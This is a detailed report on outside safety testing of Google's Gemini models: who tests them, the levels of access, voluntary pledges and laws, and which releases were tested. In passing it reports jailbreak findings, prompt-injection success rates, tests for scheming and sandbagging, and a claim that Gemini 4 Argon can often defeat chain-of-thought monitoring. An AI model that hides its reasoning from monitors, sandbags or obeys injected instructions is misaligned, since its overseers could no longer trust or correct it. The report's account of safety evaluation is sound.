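# External pre-deployment testing of Gemini models by governments and third parties

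## What is external pre-deployment testing, and who tests Gemini?

External pre-deployment testing is safety testing of an AI model by people outside the company that developed it, before the company deploys the model. The testers look for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping a novice make a biological weapon. They also look for weaknesses in the safeguards meant to keep users from using those capabilities. Deployment means making a model available outside the company, though people disagree about whether a limited or trial release counts.

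Gemini is the family of general-purpose AI models that Google has released since December 2023. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, builds the models and tests them itself. It also opens some of them to outside testing by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), its American counterpart the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and a few specialist firms that Google pays. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, Google and other companies signed the Seoul commitments, voluntary safety pledges that refer to outside testing.

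### Why a developer's own tests are not enough

A developer chooses which tests to run, how rigorous to make them and which results to publish. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades nine AI companies, treats this as a problem of incentives. An alarming result can delay a launch, which costs money, so the company has a reason to choose lenient test conditions or report less than it found. Regulators, investors and the public see only what the company discloses. The problem is worst in biology, where a company can say that publishing the details would spread dangerous knowledge. Outsiders can't check this claim, though it may well be true.

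Google has tried to separate some of its internal testing from model development. *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google DeepMind evaluated the early Gemini models. The people building a model use development evaluations to see how each checkpoint (a saved version from one point in training) is doing. Assurance evaluations come before a decision on public release and use prompts that the development team has not seen. Hiding the prompts guards against contamination, where test questions get into the training data and the model in effect memorises the answers. It also guards against Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop measuring anything useful once people optimise for it. Hidden prompts are a sensible answer to both, but they don't solve the incentive problem, because Google still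 chooses the categories, reads the scores and decides what to publish.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators also bring methods and expertise that expose a company's blind spots. They say better access reduces both false negatives, where testers miss a dangerous capability, and false positives, where testers overstate the danger. Developers have their own reasons to want fewer false positives.

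The reason to test a model before release, as well as after, is that the developer has more power to change it then. Weidinger and colleagues cite the Collingridge dilemma, in which people understand a technology's effects best once it is in wide use, but by then have lost much of their power to shape it. They recommend testing at several points. A test just before launch comes late in that sequence, but the company can still hold the model back.

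Charnock and colleagues list drawbacks of outside testing, including leaks of trade secrets, misuse of the model by a dishonest tester, and the staff time a developer must spend on supervision. They think protections used in other industries, such as non-disclosure agreements, audit trails and accounts that expire, can probably contain these risks, though this is more a judgement by analogy than a finding. Hiring outsiders also weakens the conflict of interest without removing it, because a firm that hopes for another contract has some reason not to annoy its client.

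### Capability tests, safeguard attacks and reviews

People use "external testing" for at least three different jobs, and a good result in one says little about the others.

Capability testing measures what a model can do, whether or not the public will be able to make it do so. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes many such tests. The institute wrote two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one in biology and one in chemistry, and gave them to people with doctorates or equivalent experience for a baseline. The experts scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry, and the best models have since passed both scores. Other tests measure "uplift", or how much a model helps a person do a task. When the institute asked non-experts to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, those with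 a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one as those with only the internet.

Testers attack a model's safeguards by trying to jailbreak it, that is, to find prompts that get it to answer requests it should refuse. The important result is how much work this takes. The UK AI Security Institute found a fortyfold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, and it found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. Developers can therefore hope to make jailbreaking more difficult, but these results suggest they should not expect to prevent it entirely.

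A review of the developer's evaluations is closer to an audit. The reviewers check whether the company ran its tests as it claims, whether the tests were demanding enough to find a real danger, and whether the company drew the right conclusion from the scores. They need data and logs more than access to the model, and may never query it themselves. The Future of Life Institute grades these reviews separately from outside testing, and its 2026 index records no mention of one for any of the nine companies' flagship models.

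Confusing safeguard testing with capability testing leads to mistakes. If a model refuses a tester's request for help with a pathogen, it has passed the safeguard test, but the capability test has failed because the refusal hides whether the model knew the answer.

### The testers

UK AISI is a UK government organisation founded in 2023 and known as the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It has tested frontier models, the most capable of their time, since November 2023 and had studied more than 30 by the time of its trends report. Its work covers cyber, chemistry and biology, safeguards, AI's effects on society, and the abilities a model would need to escape human control.

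CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department. CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025.

The private firms work under Google DeepMind's External Safety Testing Program, through which the company pays a small set of outside groups to test its most capable models. The Future of Life Institute's index lists three firms: Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. Apollo specialises in deception and loss of control. It looks for models that scheme against their instructions or "sandbag", which means underperforming on purpose in a test, and it has done similar work for OpenAI and Meta. Dreadnode is a security company that works on AI in offensive hacking. The index gives no separate field for Vaultis, but it lists four areas for the three firms together: loss of control, cyber, harmful manipulation, and chemical,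 biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

### The ladder of access

How much a tester can learn depends heavily on what the developer provides. The Future of Life Institute asks companies to place themselves on a five-level scale.

1. The standard interface, with the usual filters on. The tester sees what a customer would see, which is the right view for judging the safeguards as a whole. It is a poor view of capability, because the safeguards can hide how much the model is able to do.
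2. The same interface with inference-time safeguards off. These are the filters and monitors that act while the model is in use, separate from anything it learned in training. By comparing results with and without them, a tester can see how much protection the filters add. The model still refuses whatever its training taught it to refuse. Google reported this level for the outside testers of Gemini 3.1 Pro.
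3. A helpful-only model, which is a version trained without refusals. Testers use it to estimate what a malicious user could get if every safeguard failed.
4. Fine-tuning, meaning further training on data that the tester picks. This can bring out abilities that prompting alone leaves hidden, so it gives a more reliable upper limit. It also shows what a customer could make of the model if the developer sells fine-tuning as a service.
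5. The weights and activations. Weights are the numbers that training sets, and activations are the values that pass through the network as it handles a particular prompt. With these a tester can alter the model's internal states directly, or look for internal signs of lying that never appear in the output.

Charnock and colleagues sort access more coarsely, into black-box, grey-box and white-box. Black-box access allows only prompts and answers, but it can be to either the helpful-only model or the filtered one, so two black-box tests can differ greatly. Even with the helpful-only model, testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts, and the results depend on their skill at elicitation, which means getting a model to perform at its best. Grey-box access adds fine-tuning and a partial view of the model's internal workings. White-box access is full access, and Charnock and colleagues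 expect it to give the most accurate results. It also carries the greatest security risk, since a tester might be able to reconstruct parts of the model. To reduce that risk, they suggest keeping the weights on the developer's own servers or bringing the testers on site.

Many current models write out their reasoning, or "chain of thought", before they answer. Access to it isn't quite a rung on the ladder, but it gives testers a better chance of telling whether a model cannot do a task or is declining to. However, the blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, reports from Google's own safety documents that Argon, a Gemini model of autumn 2026, can often defeat monitoring of its chain of thought when it has a motive to, although it then performs worse on hard tasks.

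Testers also need enough time and information. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with three weeks or less mostly rely on existing tools and find the obvious problems, and rarely have time to build a new test or repeat one that broke. Under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that accompanies the bloc's AI law, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. During a longer window, however, the developer may keep changing the model, so that the checkpoint being tested differs more and more from the one the public will get. It also helps testers to know the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), the contents of the training data and the results of the company's internal tests. Without these, they may spend much of a short window finding out what the developer already knew.

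### Release labels and the main Gemini models

Google usually releases a Gemini model in stages. An experimental model is an early public trial to collect feedback. A preview comes later and is open to more use, but is still subject to change. General availability is the full commercial release. The public can often use a model months before general availability, so the meaning of "before deployment" is open to dispute.

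The main releases are:

- December 2023: Gemini 1.0. The largest version, Ultra, followed in February 2024.
- February 2024: Gemini 1.5 Pro, in a limited preview.
- December 2024: Gemini 2.0 Flash, as an experimental model.
- March 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, as an experimental model. General availability came in June 2025.
- November 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, in preview.
- February 2026: Gemini 3.1 Pro, in preview.
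- 30 September 2026: Gemini 4 Argon, which the Google executive Kavukcuoglu announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Developers, businesses and consumers got access on 13 October, according to Kavukcuoglu's second post on Argon.
- 28 October 2026: Gemini 4 Carbon, in a restricted preview that Newsbricks' *Google Launches Gemini 4Carbon With Advanced AI Capabilities* (2026) describes. Wider release came on 10 November, as Kavukcuoglu wrote in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (2026).
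- November 2026: Gemini 4 Neon, on the 18th, the date of Kavukcuoglu's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). A faster model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, was already out by then.

Google first released both Argon and Carbon through its Fairwind Program, which gives trusted cyber defenders early access. In a company post quoted by The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google’s new AI model*, Google said it would gather feedback from early testers while it worked on the guardrails. These testers were also users with their own security work to do, and their feedback differs from a planned search for dangerous capabilities.

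The pace of releases has also changed. The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* counts Neon as the fourth Gemini 4 model in about seven weeks. Testing four models for 20 business days each, one after another, would take sixteen weeks, so anyone who wanted to test each model for that long before its release would have to run the tests side by side.

### Where Google reports its testing

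Google has three main kinds of safety document. A model card is a short summary that accompanies a release. A technical report is a long paper on how the model works and performs, with safety as one part. A Frontier Safety Framework (FSF) report covers only severe risks. The framework is Google DeepMind's policy for finding and handling such risks in its most capable models. It defines critical capability levels (CCLs), levels of dangerous capability at which it calls for extra safeguards, and an FSF report describes how close a model has come to them.

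Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has one section on "Independent External Safety Testing" and another on work with other third parties, and its chapter on CBRN risks also covers outside testing. The report runs to 217 pages, against 14 for the model card, according to thezvi, who welcomed the length but complained that he often couldn't tell what the scores meant.

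## What did Google promise about outside testing?

Google has joined four general agreements on AI safety that touch on outside testing: the White House voluntary commitments of July 2023, the Bletchley summit statement of November 2023, the Seoul commitments of May 2024 and the White House accord of 29 September 2026. All four are voluntary. Only the 2023 White House commitments put outside testing plainly before a release, and none of the four obliges Google to hand a model to a government. (Google's memoranda with the UK government and its agreement with CAISI are separate documents with their own terms.)

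| Agreement | Must outsiders test? | Must they be governments? | Must it happen before release? | Must Google disclose it? | What if Google doesn't do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Yes, for part of the testing | No | Yes | It must publish safety evaluations of major models, but need not name the testers | No penalty |
| Bletchley statement, November 2023 | No duty on companies | Governments accept a role in seeing that outside testing happens | "Before and after" deployment, as a shared aim | No | No penalty |
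| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Yes for red-teaming; other outside evaluations only "as appropriate" | No | The company's risk assessment must; the outsiders' part need not | Yes, it must explain how outsiders take part, "if at all" | No penalty |
| White House accord, September 2026 | An outside auditor or evaluator must check the company's controls, but need not test the model | No | No | Only to a committee of its own board | No penalty |

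### The White House commitments of July 2023

Google was one of seven companies that made voluntary AI commitments brokered by the Biden administration. The companies committed to "internal and external security testing of their AI systems before their release", carried out in part by independent experts, according to the White House fact sheet reproduced in the policy archive AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, gives more detailed wording. In it, the companies promise internal and external red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weak points. The red teaming is to cover misuse, risks to society and threats to national security, such as biological and cyber attacks.

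Google would break this promise if it released a covered model that no outsider had tested, but the promise is easy to keep. A company could hire two chemists for a week, give them the ordinary public interface and do all the other testing itself, and the testing would still be done "in part" by independent experts. The companies did not specify how long outsiders should have, how much access they should get or who should choose them. They also kept the right to release a model whatever the outsiders found.

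The commitments may not cover every Gemini model. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, pointed to an accompanying White House document that limits them to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". If "current" refers to July 2023, most of the main Gemini releases qualify. If it refers to the day of each release, Google could skip outside testing for any model slightly weaker than a rival's best. The White House gave GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 as examples of the frontier, so July 2023 is the more natural reading, and it is also the stricter one for Google.

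The companies agreed in the same document to publish reports on significant new models, including the safety evaluations they had run, except where disclosure would be irresponsible. That exception could cover many of the biology tests. The companies did not specifically agree to name the outside testers.

The companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force, so by its own terms the promise did not lapse when Biden left office. It is much less clear who could enforce it. The Associated Press noted in PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023) that the companies had not said who would audit the technology or hold them accountable. The Federal Trade Commission could in principle use its general power to pursue companies whose public statements mislead consumers, but someone would first have to show that a vague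 promise was false.

### The Bletchley statement of November 2023

The Bletchley summit's text on testing contains no agreement by AI companies to let the British government test their models before release, though people often remember the summit for one. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, for example, describes a number of firms at the summit "agreeing to open up their models" to the UK institute.

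The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) is a statement from the British chair about a session on 2 November 2023. The chair named Google and Google DeepMind separately among the industry participants. The companies and governments present "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests of the next generation of models. Under the statement, developers are responsible for devising and conducting safety testing, which they could do entirely in-house. Governments recognise an "increasing role" in seeing that external evaluations take place, which should happen both before and after deployment.

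The statement does mention outside testing before deployment, but as something governments should ensure. A government can hardly do this for an unreleased model unless the company cooperates. A company that attended the session and then refused all cooperation would look as if it had acted in bad faith, but it would not have violated anything in the statement. The closest the companies came to a promise was a "shared ambition" to work together on putting the outcomes into practice.

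The UK government's press release was worded more carefully than some of the later coverage. It reported an agreement that governments have a role in ensuring that external testing happens, so that companies are no longer solely responsible for judging safety. Company leaders may have promised more at the meeting than the chair wrote down, but it is hard to hold anyone to an unwritten promise, especially when nobody can say which models it covered.

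Governments accepted their role for models "developed within their countries". It is unclear which government this means for Gemini, because Google is an American company but Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The British and American governments could each claim the role or leave it to the other. The chair added that governments remain responsible for protecting their own citizens wherever a model is in use. That responsibility gives the UK a reason to want Gemini tested, without obliging Google to submit it.

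The governments also planned to share evaluation results with other countries where a model would be used, if they could do so safely, but they made no plan to publish the results.

### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

Google and fifteen other companies signed the Seoul commitments, which are more specific than the Bletchley text. They consist of eight numbered clauses and a list of current best practices that the signatories affirm. The list contains the firmest wording on testing, a call for "internal and external red-teaming" to find severe new threats from frontier models. Because this wording isn't qualified by "as appropriate", a company that never let outsiders red-team its frontier models would be in breach. But the list sets no deadline, so a company could comply by arranging the red-teaming a month after release.

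Under Clause I, as quoted in Belfield (2025), *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, the companies will assess the risks of their models "across the AI lifecycle", including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. These assessments "should also consider results from internal and external evaluations as appropriate". The clause's examples of external evaluators are independent third parties, the companies' home governments, and other bodies those governments consider suitable.

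Several features of this wording weaken the promise. The company must consider *results*, which exist only if somebody has done an evaluation, and the clause does not say that the company must arrange one. The company also decides what is appropriate. The evaluators are only examples, so none of them can claim a right of access. The UK institute's position is especially weak because Google's home government is the American one, though the institute could still count as a third-party evaluator or as a body that the American government considers suitable.

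Clause I is still useful, though more for making a company consider test results it already has than for getting the tests done. If Google left an alarming report from an outside tester out of its risk assessment, it would need an argument for why considering the report was inappropriate, and it is hard to think of a good one.

In Clause VIII of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024), the companies agree to explain how outsiders take part, "if at all", in assessing the risks of their models. Governments are the first example of outsiders in the clause, which also mentions academics, the public and civil society. The explanation should also cover whether outsiders help judge the company's safety framework and its compliance with that framework.

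The words "if at all" mean that clause VIII requires a company to say whether outsiders take part, but doesn't require it to include them. A company that involves no outsiders can comply by saying so. A developer that gives the UK institute a month with an unreleased model would still break the clause if it never disclosed this. The clause also sits under a heading about transparency to external actors, which supports the same reading.

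Clause VIII does not require companies to admit outside testers. It is reasonable to object that the signatories plainly expected outsiders to take part, and that a company which admits nobody defeats the purpose of the agreement. The best-practice list gives this objection some support, but it concerns the spirit of the commitments, not the terms of the clause. If Google failed to explain outsiders' involvement in testing Gemini 2.5 Pro, that would breach the clause, but failing to give the UK institute early access would not.

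It is less clear how much explanation is enough. The word "how" suggests more than a statement that outside groups tested the model. A reader would probably want to know who the testers were, what access they had and whether they finished before release, but the signatories did not list these details. They also did not set a deadline, so a company could publish its explanation weeks after releasing the model and argue that it had complied.

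Clause VII adds a duty to be open with the public about how the company is carrying out the other commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial details. In Belfield's quotation, companies should still share the more detailed information with "trusted actors", including their home governments, "as appropriate". This too is a commitment to share information, and Google could meet it with a confidential document, without giving anyone access to a model.

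### The White House accord of September 2026

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, signed the *White House Accord on Super Intelligence* along with leaders of Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a single page with four layers of control. A company monitors its models during training and deployment, has an internal team check that the monitoring works, brings in an independent external auditor, and has an independent committee of its board oversee all of this.

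The auditor's job is narrow in the passages quoted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The companies will work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". This is closest to a review of the developer's own work, which doesn't require access to the model. It is also unclear whose intentions count. If Google designed a weak filter for questions about pathogens and it worked exactly as designed, an auditor could pass it.

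MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026), citing the BBC, reports a similar criticism from Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney. She said the accord lets companies "define what counts as safety" and called it "deeply unimpressive". MercoPress also notes that the accord sets no consequences for a breach. Pichai called the accord "historic and consequential".

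Defenders of the accord can point out that it covers training and deployment as continuing activities, whereas the 2023 commitments concern testing around a release. A board committee that receives an auditor's report also can't easily claim later that it didn't know about a problem. The signatories wrote that they are committed to these steps whether or not the law requires them, and that it may make sense to turn the steps into law as the technology develops. But the findings go to the board, and the signatories did not promise to publish them. The accord therefore offers less than the 2023 commitments did to someone outside Google who wants to know whether anyone tested a model before release.

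The accord also doesn't define what counts as a good audit. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the government has not appointed a common auditor and that there is no single method of testing. The companies will meet regularly to work out standards. Crowell & Moring warn that these meetings could raise antitrust concerns, which might make the companies cautious about agreeing to demanding standards.

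A separate American scheme comes closer to government testing before release. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that set up a framework for the federal government to vet the most advanced models for up to a month before their public release. Newsday (2026) reports that participation is voluntary, so the order doesn't require Google to take part. In September a group of advocates used ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) to ask Trump to release the details of the process, which were not public. Without those details, outsiders can't tell what participating companies have agreed to.

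### Google's own policy and proposals

In July 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, called for much stronger rules than these. He proposed an international watchdog that would test the most advanced models before release, taking up to 30 days for each review. According to the Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog* (2026), independent technical experts would run it and the leading AI firms would pay for it. Hassabis said Google was already talking to governments and the AI security institutes about its latest models, but that doing so "in an ad hoc fashion" was not sustainable in the longer term.

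This proposed rule would bind every major developer, but the proposal does not commit Google to a 30-day review before such a rule exists. A company can consistently favour a rule for everyone and decline to follow it alone, because following it alone would delay its own releases but not its competitors'. Still, the proposal shows that the head of Google DeepMind considers a month of outside review before release workable.

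In September 2026 several AI executives also called for embedded evaluators, outside testers who work within a company over a longer period. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, welcomes these calls and links to a post by Hassabis as one of them. The letter asks that evaluators keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the company, and take no payment that depends on their findings. These terms would allow an ordinary fee for testing. Google's general promises include none of these conditions. The 2026 accord uses the word "independent", but its passages on the auditor do not define it.

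Under its standing policy, the Frontier Safety Framework, Google "may use additional external evaluators". The word "may" gives Google an option it would have had anyway, and Google could follow the framework without ever inviting an outsider. "Additional" suggests that outside tests would supplement the company's own. This policy wording also does little to satisfy clause VIII of the Seoul commitments, because it doesn't tell readers whether Google has used outside evaluators.

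Such vague wording is common. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed the frameworks of twelve developers and found many commitments too vague for readers to tell whether the company had kept them. A company that adopted every leading practice already used by any of its peers would have scored 54%, three times the median. Developers also write these policies themselves and expect to revise them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists periodic updating as an element the policies share. The framework therefore describes Google's present plans, which Google can change without anyone's consent.

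### What the law adds

The EU and California now impose duties that overlap with the voluntary promises, and these have penalties behind them.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms that could spread across society. Google has signed the code of practice that sets out one way to comply. In the code's safety chapter, reproduced in *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), signatories agree to have qualified independent external evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to the company's own tests. They also recognise that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art.

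This is the strongest general duty on outside testing that Google has accepted, but it has two exceptions. Google doesn't need external evaluators if the model is about as safe as, or safer than, a reference model that has already gone through a full risk assessment. It also doesn't need them if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. The first exception could matter a good deal for Gemini, because when Google releases a large model and then several smaller ones within weeks, it may be able to argue that tests of the large model are enough for the others.

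The evaluators need not be governments, and signatories make most of their disclosures to the European Commission's AI Office. They report on each covered model, normally by the time they put it on the EU market, and either include the external evaluators' reports or explain why there are none. The public may see only a summary. Departing from the code isn't automatically illegal, but the AI Act binds companies whether or not they sign the code. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

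California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. By the time a large developer deploys a new frontier model, it must publish a report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk and states the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. A developer can comply by reporting that they were not involved at all, as it can under clause VIII of the Seoul commitments. SB 53 in effect adds a deadline and a fine to that clause, since the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. The deadline matters more, because it stops a company from waiting until the public has used the model for weeks before explaining its outside testing.

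Other American lawmakers are moving from disclosure towards audits. Crowell & Moring report that Illinois now requires safety audits and that California has passed laws to validate AI auditors. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes independent third-party evaluation.

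## Which Gemini releases do Google's reports say outsiders tested?

Google reports outside testing in every generation of Gemini from 1.0 to 4, mostly of the largest model. In June 2025 it wrote that it had not carried out external safety testing on any model in Flash, its line of faster and cheaper models. Google rarely names the testers in its reports. For both 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro, it gave them an earlier version than the one it released.

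The information comes from Google's technical reports, model cards and safety reports, except for the row on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which relies on the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index. The technical report *Gemini* (2023) covers Gemini 1.0, and a second one, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), covers the 2.0 and 2.5 families. Google published the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) before that second report and the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) after it. Deep Think is a variant that works on several hypotheses in parallel. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) and the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) cover the newer models.

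In the table, a dash means that the document in that row leaves the point open or that the question doesn't arise.

| Release | Document | Outside testing? | Testers named? | Governments named? | Risk areas | Version tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 Ultra, including Gemini Advanced (February 2024) | 1.0 technical report, December 2023, later revised | Yes | No | No | "A range of issues" | December 2023 checkpoint |
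| 1.5 Pro (February 2024) | 2.5 technical report, referring back to the 1.5 report | Programme described | – | – | – | – |
| 2.0 Pro (February 2025) | 2.5 technical report, June 2025 | Yes | No | No | – | Included early versions |
| 2.0 Flash, 2.0 Flash-Lite, 2.5 Flash (from December 2024) | 2.5 technical report, June 2025 | No | – | – | – | – |
| 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | Model card, updated 9 May 2025 | Mentioned, without results | No | No | CBRN | – |
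| 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 2.5 technical report, June 2025 | Yes | No | No | Autonomous systems, cyber, CBRN, societal harms | Preview 05-06 |
| 2.5 Deep Think (August 2025) | Model card, 1 August 2025 | Yes, unfinished | No | No | CBRN, cyber, deceptive alignment | – |
| 3 Pro (November 2025) | FSF report, November 2025 | Yes | Not in the passages on testing | Not in the passages on testing | CBRN, cyber, manipulation, AI research, misalignment | "Similar earlier version" |
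| 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | Future of Life Institute index, 2026 | Yes | Three firms | – | Loss of control, cyber, manipulation, CBRN | – |
| Flash models after June 2025 | None of these | – | – | – | – | – |
| 4 Argon (September 2026) | Contents page of the safety report, October 2026 | Yes | – | – | CBRN, cyber, manipulation | – |

### From Gemini 1.0 to 2.0

In *Gemini*, Google separates external evaluations from the tests its own staff run. Independent experts design the external evaluations to find blind spots in the company's work. They had black-box access to a December 2023 checkpoint of Ultra, the largest model, which Google released in February 2024 through Gemini Advanced, a version of its chatbot. The checkpoint's date shows the earliest that testing could have begun, which leaves room for several weeks of testing before the release, but it doesn't show when the testers finished.

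Google also promised in that report to keep publishing information about its testing in later reports, including "key findings" from external evaluations. This is a fair standard for the later documents because Google set it for itself.

There is less evidence here that outsiders tested Gemini 1.5. In *Gemini 2.5*, Google says the 1.5 technical report outlined the External Safety Testing Program, which combines structured evaluations with less formal attacks on the models. Google also reports there that outsiders tested 2.0 Pro, including early versions, but it describes their findings only for 2.5 Pro.

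### How Google chooses the models

According to Google's *Gemini 2.5* report, the external testing programme uses a "heuristic" of reviewing the most capable Gemini models, with the largest jumps in capability. Under this rule, Google gave outsiders 2.0 Pro and 2.5 Pro but none of the Flash models in those two families.

This is a sensible way to use limited expert time. If a large model can't help someone build a weapon, a smaller model from the same family probably can't either. Google also makes its Flash models by distillation, which means training a small model to imitate the outputs of a large one. The small model could still surprise its developers, but there is some reason to expect it to know less than the large one.

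The argument is much weaker for safeguards. Google's staff attacked the models with indirect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model reads while doing a task. The injections tried to make the model leak sensitive information, and Google counted how often they succeeded in 500 scenarios. One automated attack succeeded 63.8% of the time against 2.5 Pro and 4.2% against 2.5 Flash, while another succeeded 30.8% of the time against Pro and 53.6% against Flash. Neither model was safer against both attacks, so someone who had tested only Pro would have had a poor idea of where Flash was weak.

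Google decides what counts as a large jump, and because its rule is a heuristic, it can make exceptions in either direction. The rule worked well for Deep Think. Outsiders had already tested the 2.5 family, which includes Deep Think, but Google judged the model exceptionally different from 2.5 Pro, so it reran its full set of severe-risk evaluations and also gave the model to outside groups.

The rule is harder to apply to later Flash models. Google's statement that it had not sent any Flash model to outsiders only covers the period up to June 2025. "Flash" means that a model is fast and cheap for its generation, so a new Flash model may be more capable than an old Pro model. By autumn 2026 Google was comparing Argon with both Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.1 Pro, as thezvi points out in a review of Argon's safety documents. If 3.8 Flash was Google's most capable model for a time, the rule would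 have called for outside testing of it, but the 2025 statement doesn't show whether that happened.

### Earlier versions and unfinished tests

The outside testers of 2.5 Pro used Preview 05-06. Google labels these versions by month and day, so Preview 05-06 dates from 6 May 2025. The public had by then been using an experimental version, 03-25, for six weeks, and general availability came about six weeks later, in June. Google says it focused the testing on an early version to get early findings, and that the outsiders did not test the final candidate.

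The tests of 05-06 therefore came too late to inform the first public release of 2.5 Pro, though they could have informed the commercial release. Google also says the programme's testing included "early versions" of the model, so there may have been an earlier round, but 05-06 is the only version it identifies.

Google's own hacking tests suggest that the model changed somewhat after the outside testers received it. One benchmark has 12 hard challenges, which Google intends to be at the level of an experienced security professional. Version 05-06 solved four of them, according to Google's May model card. The June technical report gives a figure of six for 2.5 Pro, on versions up to 06-05. Part of the rise may come from extra attempts, because Google counts a challenge as solved if any one of up to 50 attempts succeeds. Still, the change was in the hardest category, where outside testing of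 the final model would be most useful.

Google's internal tests don't entirely fill the gap either. Google concluded that no version of 2.5 Pro up to 06-17 had reached a critical capability level. But it ran its tests of stealth and situational awareness, the abilities a model would need to deceive its overseers, on the 03-25 version. The outside group that looked for scheming used the 05-06 version. So neither Google's reported deception tests nor the outside group's used the version that Google made generally available. Google relied on an expectation that the model hadn't become more deceptive in the meantime, which may be correct.

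Google gives less detail about the version of 3 Pro that outsiders tested, which it describes as a "similar earlier version". Google's own evaluations found no material change in capability between that version and the final one, and it ran limited extra CBRN tests on the final version as a precaution. This is reasonable evidence about capability, but some of the outside testers were measuring behaviour. One group sent the model about 75,000 prompts on extremism and threats to democracy and counted the harmful answers. Another looked at how readily the model deceived people. A late round of training could change either result without making the model more capable. Google's comparison included some evaluations of "model behavior", but it reports a conclusion only about capability.

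The timing of the outside testing is clearer for Gemini 3 Pro than for the earlier models. Google writes that the outside findings "informed the CCL determination", its judgement of whether the model had reached a critical capability level. Google used that judgement in deciding that the model was acceptable for deployment, so at least some of the outside results must have arrived before that decision.

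Google released Deep Think before outside testing was complete. In the model card of 1 August 2025, Google calls the outside results on CBRN and cyber "interim" and says that outside testing for deceptive alignment was still going on. (Deceptive alignment is the risk that a model hides its real aims to get around human control.) The missing results mattered most for CBRN, because Google could not yet rule out that Deep Think had reached the critical level there. It released the model with extra safeguards, and reported in its November document on 3 Pro that further analysis had shown Deep Think to be below that level.

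Google also doesn't specify whether the outside groups tested the same implementation of Deep Think as it did. It ran its own evaluations on a preliminary implementation, which had a slightly different thinking prompt and a different serving set-up from the version users got. Google doesn't believe the differences matter much.

### More findings, but fewer details about the tests

Google discloses more about outside testing than it did in 2023, though the increase hasn't been steady. It disclosed the least in the May 2025 model card for 2.5 Pro. Google writes there that it performs CBRN evaluations "internally and via third party external testers", but that it is reporting only the internal ones. The quoted phrase describes a general practice and doesn't establish that any outsider had started testing 2.5 Pro.

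The omission was worst for chemistry. Google had a multiple-choice test of chemical knowledge, but at the time it ran no open-ended expert assessment of chemical risks. It said that the outside testers did cover chemistry. The card reported that the critical level had not been reached for CBRN as a whole, but any open-ended evidence on chemical weapons that existed by then was in the outside testers' results, which Google had left out.

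Google published the outsiders' general conclusions in June, in *Gemini 2.5*. The delay followed from its publication policy. According to the model card, Google publishes one detailed technical report per model family, and the next was due after the 2.5 series became generally available. 2.5 Pro became generally available about twelve weeks after the public first got access to it. If Google reserves the details for such reports, readers will get them after release, no matter how early the testers finish.

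The June report was a large improvement. Google gave outside testing its own section, with findings on autonomous systems, cyber misuse, CBRN and societal risks. Google described the groups' access and working methods in some detail but did not name them, saying only that they were "civil society and commercial organizations" chosen for their expertise.

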